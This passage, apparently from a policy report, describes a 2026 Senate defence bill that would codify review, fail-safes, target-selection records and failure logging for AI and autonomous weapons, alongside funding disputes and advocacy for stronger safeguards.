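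Congress may make some of these requirements law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would write the existing review process into law. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms and records of how they selected their targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. These records would give future safety cases a count, now missing, of how often these systems pick the wrong target in use. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The House version is less detailed, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging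 Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final bill.
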